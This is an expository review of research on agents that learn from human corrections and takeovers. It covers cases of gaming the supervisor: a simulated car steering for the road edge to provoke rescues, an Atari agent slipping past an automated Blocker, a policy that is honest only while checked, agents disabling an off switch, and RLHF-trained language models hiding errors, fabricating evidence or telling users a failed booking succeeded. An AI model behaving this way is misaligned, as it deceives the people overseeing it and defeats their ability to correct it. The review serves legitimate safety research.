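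With this comparison, the robot can treat a brief deformation from the first push as only weak evidence that the person doesn't care about the bag's shape, because even the best possible sequence for someone who does care deforms the bag briefly. Finding the best sequence takes a lot of computation, so Li and colleagues do it in advance for a set of candidate weights, by trying random times for the pushes and then optimising the forces.

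Nine people each corrected the two arms in five runs. The robot had to choose among three possible objectives, so guessing would be right about 33 per cent of the time. It chose correctly in 82 per cent of runs when it considered the sequence of pushes, which shows that people were giving useful corrections. It chose correctly in 53 per cent when it considered only the final path, and in 31 per cent, no better than chance, when it treated each push separately.

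The advantage of using the whole sequence depends on the task. In an online simulation with 15 people and a single robot, the final path was about as informative as the whole sequence, because people could correct the robot almost perfectly. With two simulated robots, the final path was much less informative than the sequence. Both experiments also gave the robot a short list of objectives that included the right one.

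### Pushes that no known feature explains

Outside the laboratory, the objectives a robot can consider may not include the right one. Suppose a robot tracks its distance from the table but has no feature for the angle of the cup it holds. When someone twists the cup upright, the push also moves the arm slightly up or down, and the robot attributes the correction to height. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) shows such a case, in which the arm began to move up and down as the robot repeatedly learned the wrong lesson.

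Their solution is to check whether the push was an efficient way to change the features that the robot knows about. The robot calculates the gentlest push, u*, that would have changed those features by the same amount as the actual push, u. Its confidence that it understands the push is

β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)],

where k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push and λ is the cost of effort. Suppose that a push has a strength of 10. If a straight downward push of 9 would have lowered the arm just as much, the difference in the brackets is 100 − 81 = 19. If a push of 3 would have been enough, the difference is 100 − 9 = 91, and the robot's confidence is about a fifth as high. Most of the second push went into something that the robot cannot represent.

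Bobu and colleagues calibrated this measure on pushes from 12 people whose intentions they knew. They then scaled each weight update by the probability that a known feature explained the push. Another 12 people corrected a robot with or without this check. The check significantly improved the robot's motion, judged by the standard participants had to teach, when the robot lacked the relevant feature, and made no significant difference when the robot had it. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes with the check.

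The check keeps the robot from learning something false, but the robot still doesn't learn what the person wanted. A robot that discounts the push will keep tilting the cup, and the person will have to push again. If gaming is the concern, this is a serious weakness, because a missing feature is exactly where the robot's objective differs from what people want. Since the objective gives no value to keeping the cup upright, the robot will tilt it for a tiny gain elsewhere. Bobu and colleagues mention that the robot could instead stop and ask the person what they meant.

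The check can also fail to detect a missing feature. In a related test, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm by hand while keeping the cup away from their own bodies. The robot had a feature for distance from a laptop but none for distance from a person. Some of the paths happened to avoid both, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the participant was avoiding the laptop. This mistake is close to the causal confusion of the car that learned to brake when its brake light was on. Adding more features makes such mistakes harder to detect, because a robot with many possible explanations can nearly always find one that fits. It then needs many varied corrections to rule out the wrong explanations.

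### Teaching the robot a new feature

A robot that detects a missing feature can ask the person to demonstrate it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) have the person give demonstrations called feature traces. To teach the robot to avoid a laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions. The robot assumes that the feature gets weaker along each trace, so every pair of positions on a trace becomes a training example for a neural network. A trace of 39 positions provides 741 pairs. The robot then uses the original push to set the new feature's weight.

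In tests on a robot arm, this method, called FERL, came closer to the correct reward than a network that learned the reward from full demonstrations. Demonstrations mostly show good paths, whereas traces also show the robot bad positions. Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, and their results were much closer to an expert's than to an untrained network's. However, nearly all were young men, all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers had told them which feature to teach. Someone who pushes a robot away on instinct may find the reason harder to demonstrate, especially if it is as vague as comfort.

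In *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions*, Hedlund-Botti, Schalkwyk and colleagues also have a robot learn a feature that explains why a person intervened. In a 48-person experiment with household tasks, adding such features improved the robot's performance, and participants trusted it more than a robot without them.

A learned feature can itself be wrong. Bobu and colleagues had trouble training their network on the positions and orientations of the robot's parts together, because the two were correlated in misleading ways. They reported results for networks that received only positions or only orientations.

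### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

More pushes do not help if every push changes the same features together. When a cup stands right next to a laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose that the person change the scene instead. The robot replays the same motion while the person moves an object until the motion becomes acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the arm's distance from the cup, path length and posture all stay the same.

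Their method, FERRET, extends FERL to learn from such edits as well as from movements of the arm. They built two main types of model. The relational model receives measurements that the designers chose, such as the distance between the robot's hand and each object. The graph models work out the relationships between objects from their positions. Ngui and colleagues compared both types with FERL in three scenarios:

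- **A laptop to avoid.** All the models learned to avoid the laptop from traces of the robot's arm, though one graph model needed more data. From scene edits, only the relational model learned the feature about equally well. The graph models marked too wide an area as bad.
- **A laptop next to a harmless cup.** From arm movements, no model learned that only the laptop mattered. From scene edits, the relational model learned a feature close to the correct one. The graph models again marked too wide an area, and FERL failed to connect the feature with the laptop.
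- **A laptop to avoid only when carrying an open cup.** FERL could not distinguish an open cup from a closed one. The graph models came close to the right answer for the closed cup, where the robot had nothing to avoid.

In the second scenario, none of the models could recover the missing information from arm movements, which shows that the problem was not the number of corrections or the learning algorithm. Scene edits supplied the information, but only the relational model used it well. That model had an advantage because its designers had already chosen which distances it should use.

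Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and did not run a user study, so it is unclear whether other people would think to move the laptop, or would move only the laptop. They argue that only the object that moved can explain an edit, but moving a laptop can change several things, including its distance from the arm, the cup and the edge of the table. The robot may still have to work out which of these mattered. The edits also took place in extended reality, where a person can move virtual objects around a virtual robot without risk. In a real kitchen, pushing the arm may be easier.

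### Planning as if nobody will push

A robot that optimises an inferred objective might also gain by influencing the person who corrects it. Losey and colleagues' mathematical description of the problem allows this, because the robot should in principle anticipate future pushes when choosing actions, and the reward subtracts a penalty for the person's effort. A robot that planned this way would benefit from making pushes unnecessary. If it underestimated how much the pushes could teach it, it might also benefit from making them difficult, for instance by keeping its arm out of reach.

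Their actual robot has no such incentive. Solving the full problem would take too long during a task, so the robot plans as if it already knew the right weights and would finish the job alone. It learns from pushes, but it never chooses a path in order to cause or prevent them. Losey and colleagues made this simplification mainly for speed, but also because they did not want the robot to rely on people to move it. The protection against manipulation is a side effect, and a more capable planner that accounted for future pushes could lose it.

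## Can an agent exploit the person who takes over the controls?

Unlike Losey and colleagues' robot, which had no reason to provoke a push, an agent that learns to value takeovers has an incentive to provoke them. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) describes a simulated car that, in one version of the method, drove straight for the edge of the road, where its human supervisor would take the wheel.

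### How HACO turns takeovers into value

In Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), a person sits at a steering wheel and watches a car drive through simulated traffic. When danger approaches, the person presses a paddle and drives until it has passed. The car gets no reward from the simulator. It learns only from when the person steps in, what the person does and what the car would have done instead.

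From these records the program learns a proxy value, Q(s, a), which replaces the expected return that ordinary reinforcement learning would estimate from rewards. At every step of a takeover, it raises the value of the person's action and lowers the value of the action the car had chosen. It also passes values backwards in time:

Q(s, a) ← γ × Q(s′, a′).

Here s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action the car's own policy would choose there. (The full rule also includes a term that encourages varied actions.) With γ at 0.99, an action that leads to a highly valued situation becomes almost as valuable as that situation, so the car can choose an action for where it leads.

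The backward step also creates an opportunity for gaming. Suppose the person's recovery at the edge of the road has a value of 1, while ordinary driving in the lane has so far reached only 0.4. One step earlier, swerving towards the edge is worth 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and staying in the lane is worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, so the car swerves. The person took over because the swerve was a mistake, but the car has learned that the edge is a good place to be. Li and colleagues explain that the value describes the person and the car driving together. The pair do recover well at the edge, but the car goes off the road without the person.

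HACO counters this by charging the car for each takeover:

C = 1 − cos(angle between the car's action and the person's action).

An action is two numbers, one for steering and one for speeding up or braking, so we can treat it as an arrow. The penalty is 0 if the car's arrow and the person's point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. A car that was already braking gently when the person took over to brake hard gets no penalty. The penalty applies only at the first step of a takeover, and a second value, Q_int, adds up the discounted penalties still to come. The policy maximises Q − Q_int, plus the bonus for varied actions. If the penalty for the rescue in the example is 1.5, swerving is worth 0.99 − 0.99 × 1.5 = −0.495, so the car stays in its lane.

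### Driving with and without a reward

Li and colleagues trained the car on 50 road scenes and tested it without a supervisor on 50 others. They mainly compared HACO with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. SAC received a reward for progress, speed and reaching the destination, minus a penalty for collisions. They used the same reward, without the penalty, to score HACO's test drives.

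| Driver | Training steps | Safety violations in training | Test success rate | Test return | Safety violations per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 0.83 | 349 | 0.79 |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 0.82 | 387 | 0.73 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 0.04 | 112 | 2.38 |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 50,000 | 77 | 0.64 | 300 | 3.39 |
| Human expert | – | – | 0.98 | 358 | 0.16 |

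HACO matched SAC's success rate after about 50 minutes of training, during which the person drove for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps. It had far fewer accidents in training than SAC, but much of that difference comes from having a person ready to take over, since HG-DAgger, which also had one, recorded only 38. The two imitation methods give the agent no incentive to provoke takeovers, but they drove less well than HACO. Li and colleagues ran each imitation method only once.

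HACO's test return was lower than SAC's, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that its cars drive too cautiously. People usually rescue a car by slowing it down, so the car learned to drive slowly and give way often at intersections. This caution is a wrong lesson, like the unnecessary recovery movements of Jiang and colleagues' robots, and the car gains nothing from it.

Li and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the risk during training. The limit depends on how often the person acts unsafely, how often they fail to step in and how much freedom they allow the car. But it applies to the person and the car together, so it would hold even for a car that constantly headed for the edge, as long as the person kept stepping in. A good safety record in training therefore does not show that the car can drive by itself.

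### The car at the edge and the car that never left

The evidence of gaming comes from ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see what that part does.

| Version of HACO | Behaviour in tests | Success rate | Return | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Usually reached the destination | 0.83 | 349 | 0.79 |
| No takeover cost | Drove straight for the edge of the road | 0.00 | 85 | 1.07 |
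| Flat cost of 1 per takeover | Stayed at its starting point | 0.00 | 23 | 0.42 |
| Fewer, longer takeovers | Reached the destination less often | 0.40 | 220 | 0.87 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the car without a takeover cost had learned to exploit the person, because constant takeovers raised its proxy value.

"Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization" attributes the flat cost's failure to slow human reactions. By the time the person takes the wheel, the car may already be correcting its mistake, and the flat cost then penalizes the correction. The angle-based cost avoids this because the car and the person are by then acting similarly. The flat cost also encourages the car to stay parked, since a person rarely needs to take over a parked car. The parked car had fewer safety violations than the complete version of HACO, so an evaluator who counted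 only accidents and takeovers would have preferred it.

This evidence is thin. Li and colleagues ran the complete version three times but most of the ablations only once, with one person in each experiment. A car that had failed to learn might also leave the road, and they did not test whether the car headed for the edge more often when someone was there to take over. Their interpretation is still plausible, because this failure follows from HACO's equations and adding the cost removed it.

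*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) repeated these ablations on a version of HACO with an extra cost for disturbing the traffic behind. The car again headed for the edge when there was no takeover cost and stayed put when the cost was flat, with a success rate of 0.02 in both cases. These were also single runs with one driver. The results are closer to Li and colleagues' than one would expect from single runs with people (both papers report a success rate of 0.397 with fewer takeovers, for example), so it is hard to say how much independent evidence the repetition adds.

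The later paper *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (Huang, Sheng and Chen, 2024) keeps a mechanism for minimising takeovers and adds a physics-based driving model as a fallback. During training, the program compares the driving model's action with the person's and carries out the one with the higher estimated value. This helps when the person is tired or distracted, which is a different problem from a car that provokes takeovers.

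### Keeping credit away from the mistake

Instead of charging for takeovers, a designer can stop the value of a rescue from flowing back to the mistake before it. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, do this for robots that also receive a reward for completing their task. They give a bonus, b, to each step in which a person is in control, and learn two values:

Q_task(s, a) ← r + γ × Q_task(s′, a′)

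Q_opt(s, a) ← r + b + γ × Q_task(s′, a′).

The robot chooses its actions mainly by the second value, but the part of that value that covers future steps comes from Q_task, which contains no bonus. In the swerving example, only the person's recovery would earn the bonus, not the swerve before it. Teegavarapu and colleagues warn that with a single value, the bonus would reinforce the actions that triggered the takeover. However, their method needs a task reward, which may have its own loopholes.

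A study of when people take over used 24 training runs in which eight people supervised a simulated robot. They tended to step in when the robot had made no progress for a while, and a single bad action was a poor predictor of a takeover. Their corrections were also worse than ordinary demonstrations. A method that treats the last action before a takeover as the mistake may therefore pick the wrong action, even if the person reacts quickly.

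A similar problem arises when a robot learns from one label per run, success or failure. If a person rescues a failing run and it then succeeds, crediting the whole run also rewards the mistake that made the rescue necessary. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) proposes applying the label only to the steps the robot takes after the person hands back control.

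Some newer methods still pass value back to earlier steps. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include all three from HACO, gives high values to people's actions and low values to the actions they overruled, then spreads these values to the rest of the agent's experience. Agents trained this way learned several control tasks, including driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The low values discourage the action immediately before a takeover, but they do not by themselves stop the high values from reaching the steps that led up to it.

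### When the takeover is the only reward

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) use takeovers as the reward signal. The step just before a takeover gets −1, every other step gets 0, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the total. They reason that people often find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, an agent that imitates the driver learns to slam on the brakes, while one trained to avoid takeovers should learn to stay out of such situations.

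In simulations, programs of varying skill acted as the supervisor. In one task, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, and a score of 100 represented expert performance. With a supervisor that scored only about 15 itself, RLIF reached 108, HG-DAgger 25 and DAgger 20. HG-DAgger and DAgger imitate the supervisor's corrections, so clumsy corrections make them perform worse, whereas RLIF depends mainly on when the supervisor steps in.

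RLIF therefore needs well-timed takeovers. Luo and colleagues' simulated supervisors used a separate estimate of how well the robot was doing to decide when to step in, and that estimate could be much better than their own skill. When the supervisors stepped in at random, RLIF's average score on a task with a robotic hand and a pen fell from 78 to 35. The method also worked with a real person supervising a robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in 20 minutes, with a success rate of 100 per cent, and to unfold a cloth, with a rate of 95 per cent.

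However, an agent can avoid takeovers without doing its task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the example of a lander whose supervisor stops it if it descends too fast near the ground. With RLIF, the lander learned to stay away from the ground altogether, so it failed at its task, like HACO's parked car.

Pronovost and colleagues analyse how much an agent can learn from takeovers by measuring the gap in true return between the best and worst policies that minimise takeovers. The gap is zero if the supervisor stops every departure from the ideal policy, because only that policy remains. If the supervisor stops only one bad action, many policies remain and most of them may be useless. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that RLIF, in a limiting case, gives all the remaining policies the same reward and favours only those with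 more varied actions.

Their remedy, called RIFT, starts from a policy that already knows something about the task, for instance from demonstrations. At each step the agent pays for two things:

cost = chance of a takeover + ω × distance from the earlier policy,

where ω sets how closely the agent must stick to what it already knew. A lander that starts out trying to land, but too fast, now has a reason to keep trying. In their tests, it landed successfully. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that the ideal solution needs no more takeovers than the earlier policy did. But RIFT can only fill in what the takeovers leave open if the earlier policy is informative.

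Takeover penalties can distort behaviour even when the agent also has a task reward. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), on robotic hands, warns that including the predicted chance of a takeover in the reward can make a robot avoid harmless movements that no operator objected to. Its method uses the prediction to help choose actions but keeps it out of the reward and the estimates of long-term value.

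*Res-HIL* (2026) describes a different compromise. The robot receives a penalty for the last few steps before a takeover, with the largest penalty for the step closest to it, but only for a fixed number of takeovers per run. This limit prevents the penalties from outweighing the reward for success, but once a run reaches it, the robot receives no penalty for further takeovers.

### Replacing the person with a program

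Because a person can't watch an agent forever, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to train a program to take over. A person first watched an agent play an Atari game, blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe and substituted a safe one. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action. After about four hours, a neural network called the Blocker learned to imitate the person's decisions and replaced the person for the rest of training.

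Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so Saunders and colleagues chose an event in each game to treat as one. These events were all easy to avoid at the last moment, so the overseer did not have to play well.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
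| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

In Pong, the same Blocker also stopped other agents, including one that Saunders and colleagues had previously trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

Penalties alone did not work as well. For comparison, Saunders and colleagues let some agents carry out catastrophic actions and gave them a large negative reward each time, but these agents never stopped completely. In Pong, the agent seemed to forget that the zone was bad after staying away for a long time, and had to go back in to relearn it. A blocked agent also forgets, but the Blocker still stops it from entering.

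In Road Runner, the agent could gain by getting past the Blocker and dying at the right moment, because this sends the player back to part of the first level, where it could earn more points than on the harder second level. An early version of the Blocker prevented nearly all deaths at first. After 16 million frames, however, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker apparently failed to recognise the danger because this part of the screen looked different from the rest. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

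The agent did not need to understand the Blocker to do this. It tried many ways of dying and repeated the ones that the Blocker missed, because they earned points. Part of the problem was human error in the labels. After Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, the death rate fell by a factor of 20. No person was watching by then, and the agent was exploiting a copy of the overseer's judgement.

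Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human work the method requires:

hours of oversight = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × number of catastrophes needed.

In Pong, a person took about 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 observations, and the Blocker, an automatic overseer, needed about 120 examples of these attempts to learn from. At those rates, collecting the examples takes a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only once in about 100,000 observations. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting the examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous work. The estimate for Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, is at least a year. Training an automatic overseer therefore takes longer with a safer agent, because the agent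 rarely makes the mistakes the overseer has to learn from.

Researchers are still trying to automate human intervention. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a learned agent that decides when to interrupt a robot, what to do and when to return control, with a person as backup. This agent keeps learning alongside the robot, whereas Saunders and colleagues' Blocker stayed fixed while the agent it supervised searched for gaps.

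### Which learning rules respond to a takeover

A designer can also choose an algorithm that doesn't learn to get round its supervisor. Langlois and Everitt compare four algorithms, three of which use the same basic update:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × Q(s′, a′).

Here a is the action that was carried out, whether the agent or the supervisor chose it, and r is the reward for that action. The algorithms differ only in what they use for the next action, a′. Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value. Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was carried out, even if the supervisor chose it.

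For example, suppose a car can take one of two roads. On the first, it plans to speed, which is worth 10, but a supervisor will make it brake, which is worth 4. On the second, there is no supervisor and the best action is worth 5. With γ = 0.9, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa value the first road at 9 and the second at 4.5, so they choose the first, as they would if there were no supervisor. Empirical Sarsa values the first road at 3.6, so it chooses the road without a supervisor.

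The fourth algorithm, evolution strategies, searches directly for the policy with the highest total reward, so it can learn to avoid replacements either by going elsewhere or by acting differently where it is. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future replacements but not for the possibility that the supervisor will replace its present action.

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on a task that the agent can do in a simulation or in reality. The agent chooses where to go, but one time in ten it ends up in the other place. Doing the task as intended earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the task earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor first checks how its policy behaves in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. The rewards in the table are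 averages calculated from these rules.

| Algorithm | Preferred place | Behaviour in the simulation | Behaviour in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit and is stopped | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit and is stopped | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit and is stopped | 0.6 |
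| Evolution strategies | Reality | Honest | Exploits | 2.7 |

Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. An agent that was honest everywhere would average a reward of 1.8, but none of the algorithms learned to be honest everywhere. Evolution strategies earned the most reward because its agent behaved well during the check and exploited the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

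Because a Q-learning agent ignores its supervisor, it has no incentive to hide, but it also keeps trying the exploit and will succeed wherever the supervisor fails to stop it. In Road Runner, such an agent would not look for cases the Blocker misses, but it would still benefit from any it found by chance. The designer therefore has to use the failed attempts to fix the reward, or keep the supervision in place.

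Ignoring replacements can also be harmful. In another test, the agent could earn a small reward by drinking whisky on its way to a goal, but many of its actions then became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it because they did not account for losing control of their actions. The other two avoided the whisky, but in a separate test they disabled an off switch that the first two left alone.

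A designer can sometimes get the right behaviour for both takeovers and damage to the robot by choosing which action the program records. For takeovers, the program could record the action that was carried out, so that Q-learning ignores the change to the agent's action. For damage, it could record the action the agent intended, so that Q-learning treats the change as a consequence of that action and learns to avoid it. This works only if the change depends on what the agent does in that situation, and not on a wider inspection of its policy like the check in the simulation.

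Langlois and Everitt's proofs cover programs that store a separate value for every combination of situation and action and keep trying every combination without end. Large neural networks do neither, and a supervisor who always blocks an action prevents the agent from trying it.

Their results also assume that the reward depends only on the situation and the action carried out. HACO and RLIF both break this assumption. HACO's backward step already takes the next action from the car's own policy, as Virtual Sarsa does, but the values it passes back come from the takeovers themselves. In RLIF, takeovers are the only source of reward. The designer of such a method has to choose the right update rule and also control how far the value or penalty of a takeover spreads to earlier actions.

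## What if the corrector can be misled or influenced?

A person can only correct errors they notice. The car that headed for the edge of the road to provoke a takeover did so in plain view, but other errors are harder to see. An agent can behave badly and still avoid correction, either because its behaviour looks better than it is or because its earlier actions have changed how the person responds.

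### The hand in front of the camera

In a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, which Dharna and colleagues retell, a person occasionally watched two clips of a simulated robotic hand and picked the one closer to the goal. The program inferred a reward function from these choices. The hand ended up hovering between the camera and an object, so it only seemed to hold the object. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

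Corrections would not have helped if the corrector had seen the same view. A person who believes the hand is holding the object has no reason to take over, and a DAgger expert would have based their labels on the same illusion. Someone who did take over and tried to lift the object would have immediately discovered that the hand was empty, but a person comparing clips cannot run that test. The remedy that worked was to change what the person could see, without changing the feedback method.

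### Judging from a log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general analysis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when evaluators see only part of what an agent did. In RLHF, people compare pairs of runs, a reward model learns from their choices, and the agent maximises the reward that model predicts.

In the paper's main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers, and the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can then stop, or it can try to install CUDA, a software package for computing on graphics chips, either with normal logging or with a command that discards error messages. A successful installation appears in the log either way. If the installation fails and the command discards the error, the log mentions only the drivers, exactly as if the assistant had stopped.

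Suppose that the drivers alone are worth 1 to the user and both packages are worth 11. A failure that the log reports is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5. The installation works half the time. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped or to have hidden a failure, so she values the run at (1 − 5) / 2 = −2. A hidden failure therefore looks better to her than a reported one, although it is worse.

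Normal logging is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and the evaluator judges it correctly. Hiding errors is actually worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, but she judges it to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. Training on her comparisons therefore produces an assistant that hides errors. The table also includes a case where the installation works only 10 per cent of the time and the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that a silent log hides a failure.

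| Plan after the drivers | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Judged value | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Judged value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with a reference policy, evaluators overestimate it more on average and also rate it higher. Here, evaluators overestimate the hiding policy by 1.5 and do not overestimate the normal one.

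A more suspicious evaluator can prevent this. With these values, the assistant no longer gains by hiding errors once she is more than five-sixths sure that a silent log conceals a failure. But suspicion causes another problem. In the 10 per cent case, the best plan is to stop, but stopping looks terrible to her, so the trained assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail, with full logging, which proves that it is not hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification: the policy reduces how much the evaluator underestimates it, but lowers its true value. They compare it to a doctoral student who goes through last week's work in such detail that an hour's meeting leaves no time to discuss what to do next. If the installation can succeed but does so less than a third of the time, no level of suspicion makes stopping look best.

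Lang and colleagues prove that deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only two possible failures in their model, provided that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. If one policy looks best without being best, and a truly best policy does not look best, then the first must show at least one of these failures relative to the second. The proof assumes that evaluators make noisy but sensible choices based on their beliefs, which Lang and colleagues consider optimistic.

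They also tested a learner that knew exactly what the evaluator would believe on seeing each log. It found the best plan in three of four cases, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. It still hid errors in the fourth case, the one with 50 per cent success. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the command would have discarded errors, so the learner cannot find out from any amount of feedback that the two versions of the command differ in value.

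A corrector who reads the commands could notice the one that discards errors and object before anything fails, while one who reads only the log would find nothing to correct. The advantage in this example comes from seeing the commands, so someone who rated each command would have it too. Reading them also takes time, since Lang and colleagues expect real logs to run to thousands of lines.

### Language models trained on approval

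Two research groups found similar behaviour in language models in 2024. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models, with about seven billion parameters, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, and tested them with real evaluators. Thirty-five people had three minutes to check each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program. The students could run the code and write their own tests, and all the evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

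After RLHF, evaluators approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly more accurate. In one of the two question-answering set-ups, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent. Each question had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have given an error rate of about 50 per cent. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0 per cent of its answers before training and 65.1 per cent after.

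The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers. For programming tasks, Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available rather than taking the reward directly from people. The model learned to write partly wrong programs that passed the evaluators' tests and were harder to read. A person asked to correct such a program would first have to find a fault that their own tests miss. Longer time limits might have helped that person, but they would have helped a rater too.

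Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users could not see the tool and disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

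In another setting, users talked about problems such as drug use, and some gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2 per cent of users responded this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while treating everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change, because such tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

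Williams and colleagues then used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the chatbot began to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harm in the drug-use setting, even at up to three-quarters of the total.

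These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the chatbots had little opportunity to influence users over time. In most cases they exploited a judgement that the user was about to make anyway, which a myopic learner can also do. In one setting, however, the chatbot could influence later feedback. Users who were unsure about trying something harmful asked it for advice. If they went ahead, they had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more generously, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic, and all their users were simulated.

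The paper also notes that a model normally knows nothing about the paid annotators who rate it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. Someone who corrects the same agent every day is more like a user than an annotator, because the agent can learn what that particular person misses.

### Monitors that keep learning

If people see too little, a program could read the whole record for them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, build on Lang and colleagues' analysis. In one of their tasks, language models searched for answers to questions and had access to a forbidden tool that supplied the correct ones. A monitor, itself a language model, read everything the agent did and wrote accusations that cited evidence. A fixed verifier checked each accusation. The agent then received

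observed reward − λ × verifier's score,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The monitor trained on the verifier's score too, and it adapted faster than the agent, so it could learn to spot each new trick. The table gives the percentage of unauthorised tool use. The monitored runs started from models that had already learned to use the tool.

| Training | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
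| Before training | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Task reward only | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Fixed monitor that gives a verdict | 100.0 | 99.7 | 37.0 |
| Fixed monitor that cites evidence | 48.0 | 97.3 | 24.8 |
| Monitor that keeps learning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Under a fixed monitor, unauthorised tool use tended to fall at first and then climb again. Once a single deceptive answer got past the monitor, training reinforced it. The Road Runner agent got past its Blocker in the same way. The fixed monitors also made Qwen3-4B more likely to pass off the tool's output as an ordinary search result. It did so in 24.0 and 48.5 per cent of cases, compared with 7.4 per cent under the task reward alone.

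A monitor that kept learning worked even when it was a smaller, older model than the agent. Li and colleagues prove that honesty can survive an imperfect verifier if its errors are too small to make a false accusation score better than a true one and the penalty outweighs what the agent gains by deceiving. No people acted as monitors in these experiments. A human corrector can also learn to recognize new tricks, but can't do so by reading every step of thousands of runs.

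### When silence counts as approval

A rater who misses an error gives the behavior a good score, while a corrector who misses it does nothing. The effect then depends on how the learner treats the absence of a correction. TAMER and HG-DAgger ignore it. RLIF and intervention-weighted regression treat it as approval, so an agent that fools its supervisor does as well as one that behaves properly.

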